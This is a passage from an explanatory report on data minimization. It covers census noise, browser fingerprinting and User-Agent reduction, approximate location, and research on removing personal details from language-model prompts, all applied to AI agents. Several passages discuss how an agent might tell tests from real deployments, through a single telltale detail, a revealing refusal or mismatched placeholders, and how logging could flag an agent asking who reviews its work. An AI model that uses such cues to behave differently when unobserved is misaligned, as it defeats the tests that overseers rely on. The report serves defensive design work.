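Noise was most visible in the smallest places. Monowi, a Nebraska village with one resident, was listed as having two in the 2020 census, and the Bureau explained that the second person was noise. The Bureau also warned that some blocks would show occupied homes but no people, and advised users to combine blocks so that the errors would partly cancel. In tests it published in April 2021, the average error in a county's total population was about five people.

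Electoral districts are made of many blocks, so the errors should largely cancel in them too, but researchers disagreed about whether they cancelled enough. Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, studied the Bureau's test files and found that the system systematically undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. They concluded that it would probably violate the rule that districts have equal populations. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021), in *Census TopDown*, focused on Texas and were more reassuring. They found that mapmakers could still balance district populations to within a tolerable margin and detect the racially divided voting that matters under the Voting Rights Act.

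The Bureau responded partly by adding less noise. It raised the total ε from 12.2 in the test files released in April 2021 to 19.61 in June, after hearing from users. The exact errors that Kenny and colleagues measured therefore do not apply to the final data. The researchers also found that the noisy data still allowed accurate predictions of an individual's race. Differential privacy permits this, because it allows readers to learn general patterns, such as how race varies with surname and neighbourhood, and apply them to individuals.

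Alabama sued in 2021 to block the new method. A three-judge federal panel declined to stop it, and the state later dropped the case. Mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The US Department of Commerce has since banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June. The preferred method is now coarsening, the department's word for generalization, which includes rounding and grouping. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort.

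According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau cannot go back to its 2010 method. The 2020 data remain as published. The Bureau plans to release sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments.

A spokesperson for the department told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not answer NPR's request for examples. Abowd, who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy as its chief scientist, said that coarsening would drastically reduce detail and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users warned that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. The association's *Explaining Department Administrative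 Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both.

The effects so far are less clear than these warnings. Officials confirmed at a statistics conference in August that the Bureau would withdraw entire data sets, according to attendees' notes cited in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26*, however, reports that the Bureau's leaders said at the same conference that they were not discontinuing any data products.

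The first major release from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's yearly survey of households, came out on 29 October, several weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the release's tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail. Most of those tables cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, so they offer little evidence about the small places that worry Jarosz. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027.

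Coarsening can also work well. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes figures collected from companies, was about to start adding noise to them when the order came. It switched to grouping and rounding instead, and says the updated method lets it publish more data. The best choice seems to depend on the size of the groups and the detail that users need. According to the notes cited by Talking Points Memo, a census official said in August that small populations are the hardest to protect and that protection also harms them the most.

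### Noise on a single fact

An agent often needs one particular fact, such as whether a database is live or a test copy. Randomized response can hide a single yes-or-no answer by adding noise. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. In one version, each person tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, people tell the truth about 73% of the time.

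Suppose 10,000 people answer in this way and 3,000 of them should truthfully say yes. On average, 2,193 of those 3,000 will say yes, along with 1,883 of the other 7,000, for a total of 4,076. The researcher knows how often people give the false answer and can correct for it:

(0.4076 − 0.2689) / (0.7311 − 0.2689) = 0.30

The estimate will usually be within about two percentage points of the true 30%, even though nobody can be sure of any one person's answer.

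An agent that asks whether a database is live gets only one answer, so it cannot correct for the noise. At ε = 1, the answer would be wrong in 27% of jobs. An agent told that a live database is a test copy might delete customers' records. A larger ε makes wrong answers less likely but also hides less.

| ε | Probability that the answer is true | Wrong answers in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 475 |
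| 1 | 73.1% | 269 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 47 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 |

The second column also shows how sure the agent can be after an answer if it starts out thinking that live and test databases are equally likely. It can be 73.1% sure at ε = 1 and 99.3% sure at ε = 5. At any ε, the noise can therefore keep the agent uncertain only by making some answers wrong.

Repeated questions weaken the protection further. If the software drew fresh noise each time, an agent that asked 11 times at ε = 1 and took the majority answer would be right 95% of the time. A developer could prevent this by drawing one answer and repeating it, but then a misinformed agent would stay misinformed for the whole job. The agent might also notice the error, for example if it was told that it has a test copy but saw new orders arriving every minute.

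Long jobs use up a privacy budget quickly. If 200 tool results each answered a yes-or-no question about the same deployment, splitting a total budget of 1 evenly would give each answer an ε of 0.005. Each answer would then be true 50.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Noise in text for language models

Researchers have also added noise to text before a language model processes it. A common method places words in a mathematical space where words with similar meanings are close together. Software moves each word a random distance and replaces it with the word nearest to where it lands. A little noise might change "invoice" to "receipt", while more noise might change it to an unrelated word.

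Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, found that sentences altered by word-level methods lost some of their meaning, read badly, and still did not protect authors well from being identified. Privacy losses also add up from word to word, so an ε of 1 for each word comes to 1,000 for a text of 1,000 words.

Paraphrasing whole texts can work better. In *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) had language models rewrite texts, using the randomness in the models' choice of words as the noise. When ChatGPT rewrote film reviews, a classifier could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as it could with the originals. A program for identifying the reviewers scored 46% lower than on the originals, but only 26% lower after it was adapted to the rewritten text.

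This result probably does not carry over to most work by agents. A favourable film review stays favourable in many different wordings, so it can lose its author's style and still be useful for that task, but a file path or a line of code may stop working if a single character changes. Similarly, *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that random changes can distort the precise cues an agent needs to operate apps and websites reliably. Its system instead removes unneeded details or replaces sensitive ones with placeholders.

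Noise is less harmful when the agent needs only a rough quantity. An agent choosing how to store a company's data may need to know whether the company has thousands of customers or millions, and an error of a few hundred would not affect its choice. But a developer could instead give the agent a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000, which would be just as useful and would not tell it anything false.

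## Browsers and phones that report less about their users

Chrome, Android and iOS use generalization on billions of devices. Like an agent's tools, they provide details one request at a time. Google and Apple give sites and apps a broad answer first and let them request more detail if they need it.

### Measuring identifying power in bits

Browser fingerprinting means recognizing a browser by a combination of ordinary details, such as its language, screen size and fonts. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google’s Privacy Budget Proposal* gives the example of a person in North Dakota who runs a test version of Firefox on a recent Mac with a big monitor. Many people fit each part of that description, but few fit all of it. Such details are quasi-identifiers, like the birth dates in hospital records.

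Researchers measure in bits how much a detail narrows down who a user could be. If a fraction p of users share a detail, it carries −log₂ p bits. A detail that half of users share carries 1 bit, and one that 1 in 1,024 share carries 10 bits. The average number of bits across all users is called the entropy.

Every browser sends sites a User-Agent string, a line of text that describes the browser and the device. Rescorla (2021), in *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget*, cites estimates that this string carries 9.8 bits of identifying information on average and that the user's language settings carry 4.9. A typical string would therefore narrow a million people to about 1,140 (1,000,000 / 2^9.78), and typical language settings would narrow those to about 38. About 5 more bits, perhaps from the screen and fonts, would single out one person.

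Details overlap here too. Anyone who knows a screen's width can nearly always guess its height, so adding up the bits for each detail overstates what a site learns. Even so, Rescorla reports common estimates of 18 to 20 bits for a whole fingerprint and cites a sample of over two million users in which a third had a unique fingerprint. These figures exclude the internet address, which often identifies a user by itself.

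### What Chrome removed from the User-Agent string

Senol and Acar (2023), in *Unveiling the Impact of User-Agent Reduction and Client Hints*, show the string from one Android phone before and after Google shortened it. Its parts, in order, are:

| Part of the string | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | `Mozilla/5.0` | Unchanged |
| System and device | `(Linux; Android 9; SM-A205U)` | `(Linux; Android 10; K)` |
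| Software that draws the page | `AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko)` | Unchanged |
| Browser and version | `Chrome/93.0.1234.56` | `Chrome/93.0.0.0` |
| Ending | `Mobile Safari/537.36` | Unchanged |

The old string gave the phone's exact model, its Android version and the full Chrome version number. The new one keeps only Chrome's major version, 93, and that the phone runs Android. Every phone now reports "Android 10" and the model "K". Both values are false for most users, but they reveal nothing because everyone sends them. The mentions of Mozilla and Safari are left over from older browsers and were already the same for everyone.

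Google announced the change in January 2020 and postponed it because of the pandemic. In 2022 Chrome began to replace minor version numbers with zeros, and by February 2023 it had simplified the details it reported about desktop computers. According to *Countdown to G-Day*, by 51Degrees, a company that sells device detection, the Android phase ended on 11 May 2023, a month late. Sites that were not ready could sign up to receive the full user-agent string until 23 September of that year, according to Google's *User-Agent Reduction deprecation trial*.

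### Asking for the detail back

Sites can still use a system called Client Hints to get everything that Chrome removed. With each secure request, Chrome sends the browser's name and major version, the operating system's name, and whether the device is mobile. A site that wants the device model or exact system version lists them in the Accept-CH header of its reply, and Chrome includes them in later requests. Other companies with content on the page, such as advertisers, receive these extra details only if the site allows it.

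Any script on a page, including an advertiser's, can get the same details more easily by calling a function named getHighEntropyValues. The script does not need the site's permission, although the site can block it. Chrome does not ask the user for either method.

Senol and Acar measured how much sites used each route by loading the home pages of 100,000 popular sites in June 2023. Of the nearly 90,000 that loaded, only 1.3% asked for detailed hints in their replies, but scripts fetched them on 59.2%. Tracking and advertising scripts fetched them on 51,630 of those 53,148 sites, and on more than nine in ten they sent the details to a tracker's server. Google's advertising and analytics scripts were the most common. *A Privacy Measure Turned Upside Down* (2024) found that the 5,000 most popular sites collected more of the highly identifying hints than the web as a whole.

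So most of the detail still reaches the companies that Google's critics worry about. The change did achieve Google's narrower aim of stopping passive fingerprinting, where a site records what every browser sends. Outsiders cannot detect passive fingerprinting, but a tracker that wants the device model now has to run a script, which they can see. Senol and Acar could count the trackers only because those scripts are visible, and they could not see what happened to the details after they reached a server.

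Little seems to have broken. Chrome's developers worried that some sites used the device model to tell phones from laptops, so their plan for the Android phase, *Intent to Implement & Ship*, was to go slowly and keep the option of reversing the change, but they did not need to reverse it. The replacement, Client Hints, caused some smaller problems. Some sites misread the new list of browser names and shut out browsers with few users. The document-sharing site issuu.com misspelled the hints it wanted and received none of the detailed ones. If a site needs a detail for its first page, the browser has to send the request twice unless the site asks for the detail while the browser is still connecting. 51Degrees complained about delays from Client Hints.

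### Approximate location

Phones have also let users give apps an approximate location instead of a precise one since iOS 14 in 2020 and Android 12 in 2021. *Approximate vs. precise location in popular location-based services* (Heitmann, Pagotto and Kray, 2024) describes both systems. Apple divides the planet into fixed regions and gives the app a position typically accurate to about 5 km, or 10 km and more in the countryside. It updates that position about four times an hour. Android's approximate location covers about 3 square kilometres.

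Android phones and iPhones both preselect precise location. Android shows the precise and approximate options side by side, while iPhone users have to notice a switch in the corner of the request. An Android app that receives only an approximate location can ask for the precise one later, according to Android Police's *How to give apps only your approximate location on Android 12* (2021). Google's *Approximate location sharing gives you more control over your location data* announces that Chrome on Android now lets users choose between precise and approximate location for websites too.

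People seem to choose sensibly when the options are equally visible. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed location requests from three imaginary apps to 2,579 American Android users. Among those who allowed access, 90.7% gave a ride-hailing app their precise location, while 71.3% gave a local news app only an approximate one. But 57% gave some access to a wallpaper app, which has no use for a location. It made no measurable difference whether an app gave a good reason, a vague one, one that mentioned advertising or none. Afterwards, only 32% of participants could identify the reason the last app had given.

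These choices were hypothetical and the researchers did not preselect an option, so the share of people who choose approximate location on their own phones is probably lower. Radar, which sells location software, predicted in *Understanding approximate location in iOS 14* that most iPhone users would leave the precise setting on.

Apps often work badly with approximate location. Heitmann and colleagues tested 36 popular apps on an iPhone and an Android phone in 2022, and 44.9% of the functions that used location stopped working. The failure rate was 70% for sharing one's location, 66.7% for finding a route and 30.7% for information about the area, such as the weather. The researchers could complete 29.7% of typical tasks, such as finding the nearest pizza restaurant and a route to it, or 38.1% when any nearby restaurant would do. One person did all the testing, in Germany, and the apps may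 have improved since.

Many of these failures were unrelated to any need for a precise location. About three-quarters of the failures occurred on Android, even though the same 36 apps ran on both systems and Apple's approximate location is coarser. A German weather app kept loading for over a minute on Android, although a forecast hardly depends on the user's street. Another app showed a map of Bristol to a user in Essen. The developers of both apps had apparently not planned for approximate locations.

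Some apps accepted the approximate position and treated it as exact. All of those that displayed a street address, street name or coordinates showed the wrong one. Others prompted users to share more. On Android, 41.7% of the apps asked the user to turn on location services, which were already on. If the user agreed, the app switched to precise location without telling them.

### The Privacy Budget and the end of the Privacy Sandbox

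Shortening the User-Agent string was one part of the Privacy Sandbox, Google's programme for making the web more private while keeping it useful to advertisers. Another was the Privacy Budget, which Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, described as its overall strategy against fingerprinting. It would limit how many bits of identifying information a site could read, and was unrelated to ε, the privacy budget in differential privacy. Under Google's proposal, *Privacy Budget*, the browser would estimate how many bits each detail reveals and keep a total for each site. Once a site reached its limit, further requests would return an error, a vague answer or the same answer for everyone. Games and video calls, which need many details, could ask the user for an exception.

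Rescorla, then at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, doubted that this could work. Because details overlap, an accurate total would require an enormous table of how often every combination occurs. Sites already read so many details that many would exceed any reasonable limit. They would also fail unpredictably, because scripts load in varying order and an advertiser's script could use up the budget before the site's own script ran. A tracker could also turn the budget into an identifier. It would read randomly chosen details on the first visit until the budget ran out. Only those details would be available on later visits, and the selection would identify the browser. Google has since marked the proposal as no longer active.

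Topics, another part of the programme, did reach users. It told advertisers a person's general interests without revealing which sites they had visited. It was meant for a web without third-party cookies, the small files that let an advertiser recognize the same browser on different sites, but in April 2025 Google confirmed that it would keep them. On 17 October, Chavez (2025), the Google vice president in charge, announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire Topics and most of the other advertising features, along with IP Protection, a plan to hide users' internet addresses. Chavez cited low adoption and companies' feedback on the features' expected value.

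*Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Xiao, 2025), the Chrome engineers' notice about Topics, reports that about 13% of page loads used it. The engineers expected that share to fall because advertisers could keep using cookies, and no other browser had shown interest in Topics. They planned to remove it in Chrome 150. That October, the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, released Google from its promises about the programme. One of these had required Google to keep everything from the old User-Agent string available through Client Hints until it removed third-party cookies. The privacy researcher Olejnik pointed out that Google had also quietly relaxed its protections against fingerprinting in February 2025.

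Google (2025) lists the shortened User-Agent string and Client Hints among the features it will continue to support. One likely reason they survived is that Chrome shortened the string for every site at once and let sites that needed more information request it, whereas Topics was useful only if advertisers chose it over cookies that worked better for them.

### Coarse by default for an agent

A developer could give an agent coarse information by default in much the same way. The billing agent's system prompt might mention only that the company is European and the server runs Linux, and a tool could supply the exact time zones or the server's version on request. Software would log each request, and a fixed rule or an engineer could block it. The log would also help the developer spot requests worth investigating, such as an agent that was meant to fix invoice dates asking who reviews its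 work.

An agent will still get any detail its task requires. The invoice repair depends on the customers' time zones, so any sensible rule would let the agent see them. Releasing details only on request therefore limits what the agent learns from routine jobs, but does little to limit what it learns from jobs that require a lot of information about the company.

The tool must also be the only way to get the detail. Few sites asked for hints in their replies while scripts could fetch them freely, and an agent that can print the machine's clock has no reason to ask the tool for the date. Developers also shouldn't rely on people to judge each request. Berke and Johnson's participants mostly ignored the reasons they saw, and an engineer who approves dozens of requests a day might do the same. A rule that ties each kind of detail to certain kinds of task would be more consistent.

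Coarse values can mislead an agent, as they misled the phone apps. A developer who gives an agent a fixed value in place of a server's real version number, as Chrome gives websites "Android 10", should mark it as a placeholder. Otherwise, the agent might install software that doesn't run on that server.

A refusal can also reveal what it was meant to hide. Rescorla noted that a site receiving a generic answer may be able to tell that it has passed its limit. If a tool withheld a database's status only when the database was live, an agent could infer from the refusal that it was live. The developer would therefore have to apply the same rules in tests and in real use.

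An agent needs far less information to recognize a test than a tracker needs to recognize a person. Singling out one company among a million takes about 20 bits. If tests and real jobs are equally common, telling them apart takes only one bit, which an agent can get from a single detail that never appears in tests.

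## Prompts reduced to what the model needs

Chrome shortened its User-Agent string equally for every site, regardless of what each site needed. To withhold as much as possible, a developer would have to know what each task requires. Researchers have tried to measure these requirements, first for film recommendation systems and more recently for prompts to language models.

### Film recommendations from fewer ratings

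A film recommender system predicts what someone will like from the films they have already rated. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) asked how many of those ratings the system needs. The GDPR does not define necessity in terms a programmer could test, so they treated a rating as unnecessary if the recommendations stayed about as good without it.

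They considered two versions of this rule. Global minimization requires the average quality across all users to stay within a set margin of the quality with full data. Per-user minimization requires the quality for each user to stay within that margin.

The researchers used about 2,500 people from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Their system learned from the complete ratings of 70% of these people and received only a few ratings from each of the others. Using seven randomly chosen ratings from each of those others left out 90% of their data. For one algorithm, which summarizes each person's taste as a short list of numbers, the typical error rose only slightly, from 0.818 to 0.843 on a rating scale of 0.5 to 5. For a second algorithm, which looks for people with similar ratings, the error rose noticeably, from 0.915 to 1.013. These differences are hard to interpret, because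 61% of all ratings are 3, 3.5 or 4 and a system that guesses the middle of the scale is rarely far off.

Some individuals lost much more than the average, and the researchers could not explain well which ones. They tried six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated and how popular those films were. For the algorithm that looks for similar people, these explained at most about 10% of the variation. A developer who removes details from an agent's jobs and checks only the average success rate could similarly miss a few jobs that now go badly wrong.

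Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, calculated the minimum data needed for each user's recommendations. Their method starts with a person's full history and repeatedly removes the item whose removal reduces recommendation quality least, stopping before quality falls below a threshold. EASE, the stronger of the two models tested, needed between 49% and 67% of the data, depending on the dataset, when recommendations were allowed to get 2% worse, and about 98% when no loss of quality was allowed.

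The threshold therefore largely determines how much data counts as necessary, and Leysen and colleagues found no obvious way to choose it. The amount needed also varied between people. People with long histories could usually give up a larger share of their data, but two people with equally long histories could need very different amounts.

Both studies needed the full data to find out which parts were unnecessary. A service that has never collected a rating cannot check whether that rating would have helped. The check is easier for agent developers, who usually already have the full information and only have to decide what to pass to the model.

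### Less data without more privacy

Removing most of a dataset doesn't necessarily hide what was in it. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, deleted individual entries from a bank's records of 11,162 customers and trained a model on the rest. The model's accuracy fell by 2% when trained on 18.75% of the entries, and by 5% when trained on 6.25%. But an outsider could often reconstruct deleted values from the remaining ones, since details such as age, income and job tend to be related. The researchers concluded that complying with the legal principle of data minimization may not provide the privacy people expect from it.

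Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, call it naive to measure privacy by counting the features someone can access. They consider it more informative to try to reconstruct the missing data, though a failed attempt may only mean that the attack was weak. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) takes this approach with software that looks for unusual events in video. For each amount of data, the paper measures how well the software detects those events and how much private information another model can infer. The operator can then look for a setting that does well on both.

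### Retain, abstract or redact

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026) looked for the version of a prompt that reveals the least about its author but still gets an answer as good as the original prompt's.

Their software first marks the personal details in a prompt. It can then retain each detail, abstract it (turning "New York" into "a city in the U.S.", for example) or redact it, which leaves only a label such as [GEOLOCATION1]. Formally, the software looks for the list of choices a that solves

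max Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)); a)) ≥ γ

Here x is the original prompt and τ(x; a) is the changed prompt. F is the model that answers the changed prompt, and R replaces any labels or abstractions in the answer with the original details. Util is the quality of the restored answer, γ is the lowest acceptable quality, and Priv is how well the changed prompt protects privacy.

Priv has no natural unit, so the researchers trained a small model to compare two versions of a prompt and pick the more private one. The model agreed with human raters on 71% of 150 pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed with one another.

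For open-ended requests, GPT-4o compared the restored answer with the answer to the original prompt. The restored answer passed only if it addressed every key point in the request. On multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly five times out of five.

Relaxing this strict standard made people more likely to prefer answers to the original prompts. In a separate study, 90 participants compared answers to original and reduced prompts. Under the strictest threshold, 32.6% preferred the answer to the original prompt, 30.5% preferred the answer to the reduced one, and the rest saw no difference. When the researchers lowered the threshold by one point out of ten, 42.5% preferred the answer to the original prompt and 26.6% preferred the answer to the reduced one.

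### A travel request step by step

One user in the study asked a chatbot to plan a trip to Munnar and Tekkady, in the Indian state of Kerala. The user had booked a flight from Hyderabad to Kochi for 25 January and a return flight for 28 January. The prompt contained seven marked details with three options each, which gives 2,187 possible versions.

The first stage of the search tests each detail separately while leaving the other six unchanged. If redacting a detail and abstracting it both spoil the answer, the software keeps that detail permanently. In this prompt, redacting Munnar or Tekkady spoiled the answer, but abstracting either one did not. That ruled out redaction for those two and left 972 versions.

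The second stage starts by testing the most private version still allowed. If that version fails, the software creates new versions, each of which relaxes one detail by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to retained. It tests the most private of these first, adds more versions after each failure, and stops at the first success.

| Detail | First version tested | Version that passed |
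|---|---|---|
| Munnar | Abstracted | "a popular hill station in South India" |
| Tekkady | Abstracted | Retained |
| Kerala | Redacted | Redacted |
| Hyderabad | Redacted | "a major city in South India" |
| Kochi | Redacted | "a coastal city in South India" |
| 25 January | Redacted | Retained |
| 28 January | Redacted | Retained |

The model could plan the trip without knowing where the travellers came from, but it needed the dates and one of the destinations. The final prompt also hides less than it appears to in the table. Tekkady is in Kerala, so anyone who knows the region can fill in the redacted state and make a good guess at the hill station and the coastal city.

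The search does not guarantee the most private prompt. It relies on a comparison model whose judgments often differ from people's, and it stops at the first version that passes. Some alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried later hid more and still got a good answer.

### Stronger models needed fewer details

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 533 prompts. Of these, 315 were open-ended requests from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations, and each contained at least three kinds of personal detail. The others were multiple-choice questions, 108 from medical exams (MedQA) and 110 about court rulings (CaseHOLD). The table shows how much of the detail each of nine models did not need.

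| Model | Redacted, open-ended | Abstracted, open-ended | Retained, open-ended | Retained, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
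| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 56.2% |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, needed only 5.7% of the personal details in open-ended requests to stay unchanged. Qwen2.5-0.5B, small enough to run on a user's own device, needed 69.7%. Stronger models generally needed less, but there were exceptions. Mistral Small did slightly better on open-ended requests than Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, and EXAONE Deep did worse than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size.

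The smallest model may also need less detail than its result suggests. A weak model can give a worse answer after any change of wording, even one that removes nothing useful. The search would count that as a failure and restore the detail.

The researchers don't know why stronger models need less, and the pattern does not hold for every kind of system. When a 2% loss was allowed, EASE needed more of each person's history than the weaker model Leysen and colleagues compared it with. This may be because a strong language model can draw on general knowledge, whereas a film recommender's only information about a person's taste is the ratings it receives.

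Zhou and colleagues found that, of the details the search redacted from the ShareGPT prompts for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 or both, 85% were redacted for both. A developer could therefore work out what to remove using one leading model and expect most of the same redactions to work for another. However, the overlap between GPT-5 and the smallest Qwen model was only 15%.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence because they cover only questions that were easy even for the smallest model. The researchers kept a question only if all nine models had answered it correctly five times with the full text, so that any later mistake would come from the missing details.

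Some models may have known the answers already. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), breaks the results down by type of detail. GPT-4.1 nano still answered the medical questions correctly with 647 of 743 pieces of health information removed, such as details of patients' conditions. It may have relied on the remaining text and the answer options, or, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have seen these published exam questions in training. If it had seen them, the result is weak evidence of how much information an unfamiliar case requires.

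### Attempts to recover the hidden details

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the reduced prompts hid the original details by asking two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to guess them. The models recovered between 2.7% and 7.7% of redacted details and between 5.6% and 14.9% of abstracted ones, depending on the collection. Abstracted details were easier to guess because a phrase like "a coastal city in South India" leaves few candidates.

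In a second test, the same models looked for details of a given type in both the original and the reduced prompts. On WildChat, their first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time with the original text and never with the reduced text. The rate fell from 89.8% to 2.2% for places and from 85.4% to 8.0% for occupations.

GPT-5 was no better at recovering details from its own reduced prompts. On ShareGPT, it recovered 2.0% of redacted details and 12.7% of abstracted ones, and it usually answered that a redacted detail was unknown.

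These rates are low, but the test favoured the defence. The models could use only the text they were given, and they had to produce the original wording. An agent could search the web or open another file, and it could work out that it is dealing with a European billing firm without knowing the company's exact name. Later research on recovering removed details has used stronger attacks.

### Models misjudge what they need

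The search is slow because it has to run the model again for every version it tests. Asking the model which details it needs would take much less computation. Zhou and colleagues tried this with eight of the nine models, leaving out the smallest because it could not follow the instructions. Each model saw the marked details and chose whether to retain, abstract or redact each one, without testing the result.

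The models mostly revealed more than necessary. Of the 1,190 details in the ShareGPT prompts, the search redacted 987 for GPT-5 without spoiling the answers. When GPT-5 made the choice itself, it redacted 164, abstracted 663 and retained 363. Mistral Small abstracted 97% of the details and redacted almost none.

The gap was even larger for the legal questions. According to Zhou and colleagues, the search could redact 401 of 402 details without causing GPT-4.1 to answer incorrectly, but GPT-4.1 itself redacted none, abstracting 380 and retaining 22.

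To test whether their instructions had caused this caution, the researchers removed a clause telling the models to prefer a stronger measure only if it left quality unchanged. GPT-5's choices on ShareGPT barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the preference for abstraction comes from the models themselves. On the medical questions, however, GPT-5 went from redacting 54.6% of the details to 82.8%, so at least some of its caution there came from the wording.

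Removing all the marked details from prompts often led to worse answers. Developers who let an agent decide what it may see should expect it to ask for too much, but blocking every name, date and place will make the results of some tasks worse. Testing the agent with and without the details is more reliable than either approach.

### Details that depend on one another

A detail may look unnecessary only because another detail supplies the same information. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied such dependencies in 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements. They removed statements one at a time and in pairs, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each version, and used another model to score the answers.

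The effect of removing a statement depended heavily on what the user wanted. When users asked the model to carry out a task, removing a statement about their social relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average. Removing a statement about their health barely changed the score, raising it by 0.19. In personal conversations, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78.

For two statements A and B, Liu and colleagues define an interaction score:

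I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

ΔR is the change in the answer's score after a removal. A negative I means that removing both statements lowers the score by more than the two separate removals added together. I was −6.05 for health combined with interests and beliefs, and +4.14 for behaviour combined with social information.

Liu and colleagues take a positive score as a sign that two details overlap, but their formula can imply the opposite. If a prompt mentions both Paris and Central European Time, and the model needs the time zone, either detail is enough. Removing one has no effect, but removing both lowers the result by 10 points. The score is then −10 − (0 + 0) = −10, even though the details overlap. If a task instead needs two separate facts, and removing one or both lowers the result by 10 points, the score is −10 − (−10 − 10) = +10. The measurements show that details interact, but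 the paper's explanation is doubtful. Some of the most extreme scores may also rest on few prompts, since the researchers divided 384 prompts among six kinds of request and many pairs of topics.

In the Paris example, the job still works if either detail is removed, but fails if both are. A developer who tested details only one at a time would wrongly conclude that both could be removed. The second stage of Zhou and colleagues' search avoids this mistake by checking whole combinations.

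Liu and colleagues also compared removing a statement with replacing it with an invented one. When users wanted a task carried out, replacing health information with invented details worked far worse than removing it, by 14.04 points, because the model based its work on something false. In personal conversations, replacing a detail worked slightly better than removing it, by 1.64 points. An agent's work is usually closer to carrying out a task than to personal conversation.

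The researchers then trained a small model, Veilmind-4B, to find sensitive statements on the user's own device, remove or replace them, and restore them in the answer. This takes less computation than the search, but even in the stricter of its two modes, the model let through 40.5% of the sensitive statements, compared with 52.6% before training.

### From personal details to a deployment

These experiments suggest that agents might not need some kinds of deployment information. Zhou and colleagues' categories of personal detail include organizations, places, dates and web addresses, all of which could reveal where an agent is working. GPT-4.1 didn't need any of the 161 organization names in the legal questions. But the software searched for information about people and did not mark statements about who checks the work, how much depends on it or whether a database is live, so the results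 can't show whether an agent could do without those.

The percentages also depend on restoring the removed details afterwards. A chatbot can write "[NAME1]" in a letter and leave software to insert the name. Similarly, if the billing agent only has to pass on a server address, it could send a request to "[SERVER1]", and software between the agent and its tools could substitute the real address. This fails when the agent has to reason about the value, as the travel planner did with the dates. Developers would also have to use the same labels in tests, so that the agent couldn't use them to tell real jobs from tests.

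Each prompt in the study was a single message, and Zhou and colleagues excluded open-ended requests that were mostly code. The search cannot run on files that a coding agent has not opened yet. The number of possible versions of a prompt triples with each added detail, so 20 details give about 3.5 billion versions, though the search normally tests only a small fraction of them.

A developer could instead run the search on finished jobs. For an old invoicing fault, for example, the company already has a correct repair and automated tests that can check a new one. An agent could attempt the same repair with different details withheld each time, and the tests would check its work more reliably than GPT-4o judges a travel plan. The developer could then use the results to write rules for similar jobs.

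An agent may still recognize real use from a prompt reduced in this way. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could recover particular words, but did not ask them whether a prompt came from a real user. A rambling travel request with booked flights and a tight schedule could still look genuine after most of its names are removed.

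## Web agents that see a filtered page

A web agent operates a browser on its user's behalf and gets much of its information from pages nobody has checked in advance. A developer can trim the prompt before the job begins, but not a page the agent has yet to open. Researchers working on this problem use "data minimization" for two different aims. Some try to stop the agent from sharing facts it doesn't need to share, while others try to stop those facts from reaching it.

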